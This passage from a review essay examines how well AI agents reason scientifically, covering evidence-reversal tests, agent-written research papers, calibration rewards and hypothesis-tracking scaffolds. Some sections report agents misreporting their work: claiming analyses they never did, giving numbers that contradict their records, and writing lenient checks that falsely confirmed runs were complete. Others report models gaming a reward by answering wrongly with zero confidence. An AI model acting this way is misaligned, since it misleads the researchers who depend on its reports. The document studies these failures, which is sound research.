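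The models are now old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and the Claude version from September 2025. Claude revised a refuted hypothesis in three times as many traces as GPT-OSS-120B did, although Ríos-García and colleagues emphasise how similar the models' reasoning was. Since models from the same period differed that much, the rates may well be different for models released in 2026.

### Changing the evidence behind a question

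A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) changed the data behind a question and checked whether the agent's answer changed too, which avoided relying on the written reasoning.

The test used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of gene activity in individual cells. Each question had three altered versions of its data.

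| Version | Example of the change | What an agent guided by the data should do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence intact | Shuffle the order of cells and genes | Give the same answer |
| Evidence withdrawn | Delete the gene in question | Change the answer or report that the data can't settle it |
| Evidence reversed | Swap the values of two genes | Switch to the option that the data now support |

Before the experiment, Zhang and Li chose a statistic for each question that determines which option the data support. They recalculated it on every version of the data to confirm that the change had worked. They also passed every file, including the originals, through the same program to remove clues to the alterations. During development, one agent had discovered a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file. Each run began in a fresh workspace without web access. The researchers also compared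 shuffling with running the agent again. In both cases the Claude agents gave the same answer 98% of the time, so larger changes in the other versions were unlikely to be chance.

One question was which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. All 16 runs chose the correct answer, PECAM1. When the researchers deleted PECAM1 from the data, all 16 still chose it, although three reported that the data could not support an answer. Claude Opus 5.5 detected that the gene was missing and chose it as "the only option left". The researchers then swapped the values of PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, so that PAX7 had the pattern expected of an endothelial marker. Five runs chose PAX7, and the other 11 still chose PECAM1.

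Zhang and Li summarise the results as evidence-grounded accuracy. An answer counts only if it is correct on the original data, the agent changes it or reports a problem when the evidence disappears, and the agent follows the evidence when it is reversed.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
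| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The agents could answer most of the questions from the text alone. Haiku was the least accurate on the original data but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because, when evidence was withdrawn, it sometimes changed its answer without saying that evidence was missing. When Zhang and Li required agents to say so explicitly, every agent's score fell to between 17% and 28%.

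### When keeping the old answer is reasonable

Some of these refusals to change an answer are defensible. The hamstring question asked which marker "was used", which refers to a published study, so PECAM1 remains the right answer however the file is altered. A surprising measurement may also be wrong. In one reversed dataset, Sonnet found that the gene for rhodopsin, a pigment of the eye's rod cells, was most active in cone cells. It concluded that someone had mislabelled the column and answered "rods".

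Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that biologists are wrong about which cells use a gene, and one in 100 that a column has the wrong label. After an agent sees the reversed result, a wrong label is still about ten times as likely as an error by biologists. Keeping the old answer and pointing out the conflict would be good reasoning, and it would satisfy Thais and colleagues' norm of coherence.

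But most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed the reversed evidence only 67% of the time when the new result was biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of different cell types, even though prior knowledge gave them little reason to reject it.

Zhang and Li tested the influence of prior knowledge by replacing gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while their accuracy with data fell only from 94% to 91%. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. These agents could analyse the data well enough to reach the right answer, but when they saw familiar names they often relied on what they already knew. Hiding the names also removed other clues to meaning, so memory may not fully explain the results.

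The question format made the problem worse because the Claude agents had to pick a gene even after reporting that its measurements were missing. When the researchers added an option stating that the data were insufficient, the agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never when the evidence was intact.

Language models that graded the work had a similar fault. A judge with the original answer key usually gave a lower score to a run that followed the reversed data than to one that ignored them, and the run that followed the data scored higher in only 12% of comparisons. This rose to 83% when the prompt specified that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer. If a developer used the first judge's scores as rewards and any answer keys were out of date, training would favour agents that trusted the key over the data.

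Models could rely less on memory in four synthetic genetics problems, where the difficulty was making precise estimates. On one problem, Opus estimated a difference of 1.87 when the true value was 2.40. After the researchers swapped the two groups, it estimated −1.87. Its estimate changed exactly as it should have with the evidence, but it scored zero both times because its estimates were too far from the true values.

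Eighteen questions from one field are a small sample. The experiment also compared only finished models, so it can't separate what they learned in pretraining from how fine-tuning taught them to use it. Its great strength is that the researchers knew which answer each dataset supported, something rarely possible in real research.

### Writing a paper on an open problem

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that nobody had yet done. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields from quantum computing to plasma physics. Some had a target, such as reconstructing a function faster than existing methods. About half were exploratory, such as finding where a theory stops working or how much noise an algorithm can tolerate. All the work was computational, so an agent could do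 it without a laboratory.

Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a full description of the task. It had no time limit, could search the internet and could return to its work in up to five further rounds. It then submitted a paper with its supporting code and records.

The scientists' requirements became a checklist covering integrity, completeness and sufficiency. Integrity meant, among other things, that every number in the paper had to match the records. Completeness meant that the required files and documents were all there. Sufficiency meant that the work met the scientific standard the scientist had set. The task description listed all the conditions, so agents did not fail because of hidden rules.

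Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check.

| Model | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% |
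| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

The zero partly reflects strict marking, because a paper failed if it missed a single condition. A paper with a 98% chance of meeting each of 50 independent conditions would meet all of them only 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues also report how many papers met at least 90% of the conditions in each part. By that measure, the scientific standard was met by four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers, three each from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two from Claude Fable 5. Six of the nine agents still had no paper that passed the integrity check.

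The most common integrity failures were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent had not done (68). Some of these failures may have been careless rather than deliberate, since the write-up of a long project can stop matching the work, and only two papers presented values typed into the code as if the agent had computed them. But a reader of the finished paper could not tell a careless false statement from a deliberate one, and either would make the result unsafe to build on.

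GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. It graded every paper four times, and a condition counted as met only if at least three gradings agreed that it was. This reduces random error, but not a bias that all four gradings share. A model may favour work that resembles its own, so GPT-6 Astra's first place needs confirmation from another judge. Favouritism can't explain the main result, though, since the judge failed all of its own papers too. The main results include no papers by human researchers graded under the same rules, so we don't know how many would pass.

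### How the agents went wrong

Lee and colleagues read the records behind 64 of the papers. In 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check for missing results, using the first program's list of experiments. This check reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started, and the agent relied on that report in its later reviews.

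In 34 cases, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but recorded the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method beat the existing one in one comparison and lost in another. After many attempts to improve it, the method still missed its data-efficiency target and performed worse on all three materials chosen to test whether it carried over. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote up these results, including the failures.

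The second case is less clearly a fault. Reporting that a method doesn't work is honest, and scientists have to stop work at some point. Lee and colleagues object to the agent giving up on the objective, not to the negative result. Even so, an agent that reports its failure accurately has done something most agents in this study did not.

More time did not produce better papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked for a median of 19.5 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol for 2.9. When Lee and colleagues compared longer and shorter projects by the same agent, they found no clear relationship between time spent and quality.

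### Success in mathematics

The record in mathematics is very different. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark is a set of research-level problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on the corrected version in September 2026 and went on to solve the last problem that every model had failed. The two scores come from different versions of the set, but corrections can't account for an improvement of that size.

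These problems have known answers, so they test whether a model can solve hard mathematics, not whether it can discover anything. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) is more relevant to discovery. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture. Both subjects are central to modern mathematics.

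Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid, however strange the reasoning that produced it. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and judge whether the result is interesting. The other manuscripts have no Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors. Outside experts had one day to examine them by 7 October, so it is too early to treat their results as established.

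Even with these reservations, the Lean proofs are hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuned models can only repeat what they have memorised for tests. To prove something new, a model has to try approaches, recognise which ones fail and look for others. This is real inquiry, although it involves no measurements or uncertain evidence.

### Two projects judged by their authors

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied a case between mathematics and laboratory science. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The papers' own authors then graded the attempts, as Lee and colleagues note.

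The agents did all the engineering themselves, which until recently would have been an impressive result on its own, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

Two projects are too few to establish a success rate. The authors also had their own answers in mind and may have judged a different approach harshly. But they knew the questions better than anyone else, and their verdict separates two skills that a single score would combine. The agents could write and run the experiments but could not produce research that an expert would accept.

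### Does success depend on a checker?

Models have done best where a program can check the result, as we would expect if verifiable rewards had shaped their abilities. A checker also helps while the model is working. An agent with Lean can submit a proof, read the error and try again until the proof passes. A chemist's agent has no program that can detect when it has explained away the wrong signal.

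This explanation is incomplete, however, because much of what went wrong in *Into the Unknown* was easy to check. An agent could have compared the numbers in its paper with its own records, or its completed runs with its original plan, and it had advance notice that the judge would do so. Several agents wrote checks, but these tested too little. So an agent can fail at a task that is checkable in principle when it has to decide for itself what to check.

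Zhang and Li found that agents followed unfamiliar evidence 93% of the time when the gene names were hidden, even though nobody told them during the run whether they were right. Models can evidently draw sound conclusions from data without a checker, at least on short questions with four options.

Mathematics also differs from laboratory science in that a valid proof settles a question, while an experiment usually leaves some doubt about the instrument, the sample or the theory. The results are also reported differently. Lee and colleagues counted every paper their agents wrote, whereas OpenAI published a collection of finished manuscripts, which doesn't show how many attempts failed.

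A fairer comparison would keep the scientific problem the same and change only whether agents can check their answers. Researchers could, for example, give two groups of agents the same unknown molecule and let only one group test each proposed structure against the correct answer. If only that group succeeded, the skill missing from the other would be judging evidence rather than thinking of hypotheses. Running the test on one model before and after fine-tuning would show whether the training had changed that skill.

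## Changing the reward to train what is missing

If a model reasons badly, developers can try changing the reward, and the result is also evidence about the cause. If two copies of a model go through training that is identical except for the reward, and only one becomes overconfident, the rewards explain the difference.

Poor scientific reasoning could also come from the pretraining data, a model too weak to do better, or a scaffold that doesn't keep track of hypotheses, and each explanation needs its own test.

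| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The reward, with the same starting model and questions | The weakness shrinks |
| Pretraining data | The data, for example by adding records of failed experiments | The weakness appears before fine-tuning and shrinks with the new data |
| Capacity | The size or ability of the model | The weakness shrinks only in stronger models |
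| Scaffold | The software around an unchanged model | The weakness shrinks without retraining |

A new reward can also correct a weakness that the old reward did not cause. To find out whether the old reward caused a weakness, researchers have to test the pretrained model too.

Shapira and colleagues proposed a penalty for agreement but did not train a model with it. Other researchers have used rewards for calibration in full training runs, so calibration provides the best evidence so far.

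### A penalty for misplaced confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence after each answer and used this reward:

reward = C − (q − C)²

C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error that dates from 1950. Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right.

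| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

If the model states 60%, it earns 0.6 for correctness and loses 0.24 to the penalty, on average. Claiming certainty raises the average penalty to 0.4. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average works out as:

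average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when q, the confidence the model states, equals p, its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In theory, it gains nothing by giving up accuracy for calibration.

This reward is closely related to the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues recommended for tests, which makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above a chosen threshold, t. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging this rule over many thresholds produces a reward for stating confidence honestly. A model that states 60% in effect answers at every threshold below 60% and abstains at the rest. Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) in the average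 gives Damani and colleagues' reward.

Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the models often lacked the evidence they needed. They tested the models on these questions and on six other datasets, including GPQA.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
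|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The new reward almost eliminated it on HotpotQA, with little change in accuracy. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, the error was 0.10 with the new reward and 0.26 with the ordinary one, and accuracy was again almost the same.

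The remaining error of 0.21 on other datasets is large. Even on HotpotQA, a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The stated confidence is useful, but a scientist would still have to check confident answers.

### Did the old reward cause the overconfidence?

Damani and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could improve calibration as much as the penalty did. When they asked the model trained only for correct answers to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip this analysis, so most of the improvement came from training.

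The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reward, because the model trained only for correct answers had not practised stating its confidence. Tan and colleagues' experiments come closer, because their task always asked for both an answer and a confidence, even when the reward ignored the confidence. Models trained with that reward were the most overconfident, while those trained with a suitable penalty were much better calibrated. The pattern was similar across most of their tests, though all three models were small.

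These results show that the choice of reward affects overconfidence, but the pretrained Qwen model was already overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.53 on HotpotQA. Training for correct answers reduced this error, probably because the model's accuracy rose towards its high confidence. On the other datasets, where the questions were unfamiliar and accuracy barely changed, the same training raised the error from 0.40 to 0.46.

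In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) also found evidence that such training increases confidence. Training Qwen3-8B for correct answers raised the average probability it assigned to its own answers on AIME problems from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, although it still got most of the problems wrong.

Capacity can't be the whole explanation either, since a model with seven billion parameters learned to state its confidence much more accurately.

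### When a wrong answer pays better

A model rewarded only for calibration can earn the full reward by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with only the Brier penalty, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

Adding a reward for correct answers closes the loophole only if the penalty isn't too large. With twice Damani and colleagues' penalty, a model that states its confidence honestly earns this on average:

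p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

The average score for an honest attempt is negative whenever p, the model's chance of answering correctly, is below 0.5. On a question that the model has a 30% chance of getting right, an honest attempt loses 0.12 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence loses nothing. The table shows how accuracy changed on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs.

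| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Damani and colleagues' penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With twice that penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Performance fell most on the harder questions, as the formula predicts. By the end of training, models with faulty rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly affected it on another, so a developer who tested on only one dataset could easily miss the fault.

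Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid the problem. As the model states higher confidence, its reward must rise if the answer is right and fall if it is wrong. The model must get its highest average reward by stating its true confidence, and that average must rise with its chance of being right. Rewards that meet these conditions can still penalise overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, which might suit a laboratory where a false claim would waste months of work.

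A calibration reward still doesn't determine how a model should handle a question that the evidence can't answer. The model could guess with low confidence, or say with high confidence that there isn't enough information. Tan and colleagues leave this choice to future work. In scientific work, saying that the evidence is insufficient is often the better answer, but the answer key has to count it as correct.

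### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that combining the two goals in one reward makes models less accurate. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics in three ways and asked each version to state its confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Average accuracy, five tests | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 40.0% | 57.4% | 0.37 |
| Damani and colleagues' combined reward | 32.8% | 56.5% | 0.14 |
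| Separate rewards for answer and confidence | 41.6% | 60.8% | 0.13 |

The fall on AIME amounts to about two problems, because the competition has only 30. The average loss was less than a point, and the combined reward produced higher accuracy on three of the five tests. The average loss is larger if the baseline is the 60.4% that the correctness-trained model averaged when Ma and colleagues took its confidence from its internal probabilities instead of asking for it. The combined reward also did worse in programming, where accuracy on one test was 26.7%, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward.

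Damani and colleagues' proof does not rule out such losses, because it describes the best possible result, not how training reaches it. The formula p² suggests one reason why hard problems cause trouble. If a model's chance of success rises from 20% to 30%, the ordinary reward increases by 0.10 on average, but the combined reward increases by only 0.05. The combined reward gives more credit than the ordinary reward for improving answers that are already likely to be right.

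Ma and colleagues reward the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence written after them only for calibration. They score the confidence against a target that mixes the result of that attempt with the success rate of all eight attempts at the question. If five are right, the success rate is 62.5%, which is a much steadier guide than a single 1 or 0. When they trained with a combined signal instead, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and calibration error doubled from 0.13 to 0.26.

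This is good evidence that calibration can improve without reducing accuracy, though Tan and colleagues point out that the method lacks the theoretical guarantee of honest confidence. The method scores confidence by its absolute distance from the target. If the target were only the result of the attempt, a model with a 60% chance of success would do best by claiming 100%. Including the group's success rate in the target reduces this incentive.

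All these rewards need answers that someone can mark, so a model may learn when it is likely to match an answer key and still misjudge a new theory. Even so, these rewards train the model to judge when its answers are likely to be right, a skill that a reward for correct answers alone does not target.

### Rewarding the steps

A reward based only on the final answer gives full marks for simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, even though the method is wrong. Process rewards score each step of the reasoning instead. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They trained a reward model to estimate the chance that each step was correct, and multiplied the estimates to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps, each estimated at 95%, would score about 60%.

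Lightman and colleagues used this score to choose the best of many attempted solutions to each problem. The chosen solutions were right for 78% of a sample of test problems, a higher share than with a reward model trained on final answers. The experiment shows that people's judgements of steps help to identify good solutions. It does not test whether a model rewarded for its steps would keep reasoning soundly, because they did not train the model that wrote the solutions on these scores.

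Labelling steps by hand is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang et al., 2023) automated the labelling by having a model complete a solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reached the right answer. But this measures whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is valid. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, but it would score very well because it gives the correct answer, 1/4.

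Steps in a scientific investigation are even harder to judge. Repeating a measurement may waste time or reveal a faulty instrument, and it may not be clear which until much later.

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that reasoning itself should become a training target. They suggest that the rewards could come from their scientific tasks, which include tools and ways of scoring an agent's full record. They did not train a model this way. If developers rewarded every revision that followed a refutation, an agent could make its record look like good science by proposing a hypothesis it expected to fail, refuting it and then presenting the hypothesis it had favoured all along.

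Zhang and Li's method of reversing the evidence in a dataset might be harder to exploit. A developer could reward a model only if it answered both the original and the reversed version correctly, which it could not do by repeating a memorised answer. The training data would also need some files with real faults that the model should report. Otherwise the model might learn to accept any measurement it was given.

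### Rubrics and feedback for open-ended work

Open-ended work rarely has a single right answer, but people can often list what a good answer should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. In one version, a judge model checked each criterion separately, and the reward was a weighted average of the results. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave a single score. Both methods were more specific than asking a judge to rate an answer overall.

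A weighted average lets one quality make up for the lack of another. Suppose a rubric gives five points for a conclusion that fits the data, three for mentioning conflicting evidence and two for proposing a useful test. A lucky guess with no explanation scores five out of ten, and so does a careful discussion that reaches the wrong conclusion.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, avoid some of these trade-offs by checking basic requirements first. They trained a model to write interactive web applications. Code with an invalid format or source-code errors earns 0, and code that would fail when run earns 0.1. Only working applications are eligible for a rubric score between 0.2 and 1:

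reward = 0.2 + 0.8 · (1 − penalties)

An application with penalties of 0.25 earns 0.8. Attractive design cannot compensate for code that doesn't run. A reward for scientific papers could likewise give 0 to any paper whose numbers contradicted its own records, a failure that Lee and colleagues found to be common.

Jin and colleagues also use the judge's diagnosis to set how much each part of an answer counts in training. GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a mistake in one line counts against all the others. In their version, when an answer scores below its group's average, code directly responsible for a fault counts 3 times as much as unrelated code, and code related to the fault counts 1.5 times as much. If the answer's advantage is −0.5, the faulty code gets −1.5 and unrelated code gets −0.5. When an answer scores above average, the faulty parts get no extra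 credit, and the rest counts 1.2 times as much as usual.

The same method could help with the chemistry run in which Claude ruled out an isopropyl group and then submitted a structure containing one. A reward based on the final structure would discourage every step in the run, including the correct interpretation of the spectrum. With a diagnosis of the error, training could focus on the decision to disregard that interpretation.

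On MiniAppBench, a test of web applications, the model's pass rate rose by 14.4 percentage points, from about 27% after supervised fine-tuning to 41.25%. Its score on another test, ArtifactsBench, rose by about 4.5 points, to 76.19. These are useful gains on work with many acceptable results. But the judge relied largely on source code to infer how an application would behave. An environment for laboratory science would have to supply real or simulated results, and its judge would have to distinguish a bad experiment from a good one with a surprising result.

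### Training a model to judge ideas

A developer could reward a language model's ideas using a reward model like the one Bao and colleagues trained on biologists' ratings. But that reward model still often disagreed with the biologists, and its mistakes would matter more the more strongly the language model was optimised for its scores. The language model might learn to make ideas sound novel without making them any better.

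In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) suggest learning from public peer reviews of papers and research proposals. Reviews of proposals are especially useful because the reviewers don't yet know the results and have to judge whether the question is worth asking. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to deal with reviewers' consent, privacy and copyright, and they don't report any training results.

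Their proposal also faces one of their own objections, that learning from human preferences pushes models towards consensus. They asked 12 models from four companies to propose new hypotheses based on about 100 papers in materials science and biology, and collected ten answers per model for each paper. On the materials papers, the similarity in meaning between hypotheses was 0.64 for models from different companies and 0.72 for repeated answers from the same model, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Taking ten hypotheses from ten different models, rather than all ten from one model, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6.

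So asking several chatbots for ideas may add less variety than a researcher would expect. But the experiment can't show that preference training caused the similarity. The models probably learned from many of the same papers in pretraining, and Bisht and colleagues did not test the pretrained versions for comparison. They describe their result only as consistent with the effect of preference training.

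Bisht and colleagues also give evidence that missing data can matter. Journals seldom publish failed experiments, so models have few examples of when to abandon an idea. In a 2016 study they cite, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on previously unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. The model chose conditions for new experiments more successfully than experienced chemists. It was not a language model, but the result suggests that changing the reward would not fully make up for the missing records. Bisht and colleagues propose registering every AI-generated hypothesis before anyone tests it, which would preserve the failures too.

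### Making an agent record its beliefs

The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, introduced in July 2026, changes the scaffold and leaves the model as it is. The agent keeps a permanent register of its hypotheses and follows these rules:

1. It records each hypothesis with a prediction to test and a belief, from 0 to 1, that the hypothesis is true.
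2. It can change that belief only after attaching evidence and explaining how the evidence bears on it.
3. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below.
4. It can set aside a hypothesis that it can't test further, but has to give a reason.
5. It can refine or combine hypotheses only after they have some evidence or a verdict.

Takahara and Mizoguchi asked agents running GPT-5.5 which crystal structures a particular simulation model favours, and why. An agent could calculate the preferred structure of each compound but had to work out the general rule. On one task, an agent proposed that a known electronic effect explained the pattern, with an initial belief of 0.50 that fell to 0.14 after it saw the evidence. It then tried a refined version, and the evidence reduced its belief in that from 0.58 to 0.18. These failures led it to look elsewhere,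 where it found an exception that became part of its final rule.

The researchers compared the protocol with an ordinary planning agent that had the same model, goal and computing tools, and ran each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs. With the protocol, evidence led directly to a change of belief 78% of the time.

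This contrast partly results from how the comparison was set up. The protocol had a tool for attaching evidence and updating beliefs, and each successful use counted as an update. The planning agent had no such tool, so it may have revised its beliefs without recording the change in a form the researchers would count. Takahara and Mizoguchi also don't report whether the protocol led to more accurate conclusions. The agents tested their final rules on new compounds, but the paper doesn't compare those rules with the planning agent's.

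The rules also leave the agent to judge its own evidence, since it chooses every belief and certifies that its calculations are sound. An auditor could at least check whether the size of a change in belief is reasonable. For example, the agent's belief in one hypothesis fell from 0.35 to 0.16. By Bayes' rule, which relates beliefs to the strength of evidence, that drop is justified if the evidence was about 2.8 times as likely when the hypothesis was false as when it was true. The protocol doesn't require the agent to do this calculation.

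New hypotheses formed by combining earlier ones had an average starting belief of 0.81, already above the threshold for support. No hypothesis that began above 0.7 was refuted. The agent may have chosen these hypotheses well, or it may not have tested them hard enough, as Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge. They suggest using automatic checks or a separate agent to review the evidence.

### Can a scaffold repair the reasoning?

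Ríos-García and colleagues say that better scaffolds alone can't fix the weaknesses they found, partly because the choice of scaffold made little difference to success. But they compared only two general-purpose scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the model called its tools. Neither made the agent state a belief or connect it to evidence, so the small difference between them is weak evidence about a scaffold designed to do so.

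The experiment with partial solutions is stronger evidence, because agents went off course even after a good start in tasks that required investigation. But unlike an example, the protocol can prevent a hypothesis from being marked as refuted until the recorded belief in it is low enough.

The protocol therefore shows that a scaffold can change what an agent does and records. It doesn't yet show that a scaffold can improve its judgement. Its effects also depended heavily on the model:

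| Model | Average hypotheses per run | Average generations of refined or combined hypotheses | Hypotheses left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.7 | 4.7 | None |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7 | 1.7 | 36% on average |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 0.7 | None in two runs, all in the third |

In that third run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and did calculations but never attached the results as evidence. More hypotheses don't necessarily mean better science, but leaving all three unresolved is clearly a failure to use the protocol. Takahara and Mizoguchi agree with Ríos-García and colleagues that a scaffold can't replace an able model.

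A fair test would be to run the protocol on problems with known solutions, such as Ríos-García and colleagues' unknown molecules, and count how often the agent was right. If accuracy rose without retraining, the model already had much of the necessary ability and needed help to use it. If only the records improved, the protocol would still help people checking the work to find mistakes.

### One score and shifting aims

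Bisht and colleagues raise a more basic objection to training AI scientists with rewards. An investigation has several aims, and their importance changes as results come in, so a single score fixed at the start may later reward the wrong thing.

Their example is the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that carries ions through a solid-state battery. Suppose a simulation predicts that a material will conduct ions well, but the material performs badly in the laboratory. An agent rewarded for agreement between simulation and experiment might discard it and choose a material whose results match the simulation better. A good scientist might investigate the mismatch, because it could reveal a mistake in the simulation or an unknown obstacle at the boundaries between crystals.

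Such anomalies can be important. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, but it led to the recognition of quasicrystals and a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues argue that a statistical model would probably have dismissed the pattern because it contradicted the literature.

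A score can also affect which questions people study. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics across science narrowed by 4.63%. They attribute this to a preference for problems with plentiful data and measurable goals.

The best reply is that these examples show flaws in particular scores, not in scoring in general. A developer could reward an agent for accurately predicting new experiments, including ones where the current theory fails, rather than for agreeing with that theory. Suppose a theory works in 90 of 100 test conditions and an anomaly affects the other ten. An agent that ignores the anomaly scores 90% if every condition counts equally. If the ordinary and anomalous conditions each make up half the score, it gets only 50%, so it has much more to gain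 from finding out what went wrong.

Training can also require the agent to change its objective partway through a task. In a simulated project, the agent might begin by searching for high conductivity, then discover that the most conductive material can't survive contact with the battery's electrodes. The reward would still be one number at the end, but it would depend on how well the agent changed its objective to account for this constraint. Bisht and colleagues recommend scientific simulators as a source of training rewards, along with a lasting record of beliefs that can change as evidence arrives.

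This reply works best where someone can build a realistic simulator. The designer still has to decide which anomalies to include, and an agent could learn to expect those and miss others. A simulator also can't determine whether a new battery material is more worth studying than a cheaper way to recycle old batteries, because that depends on what people need and what they hope to understand.
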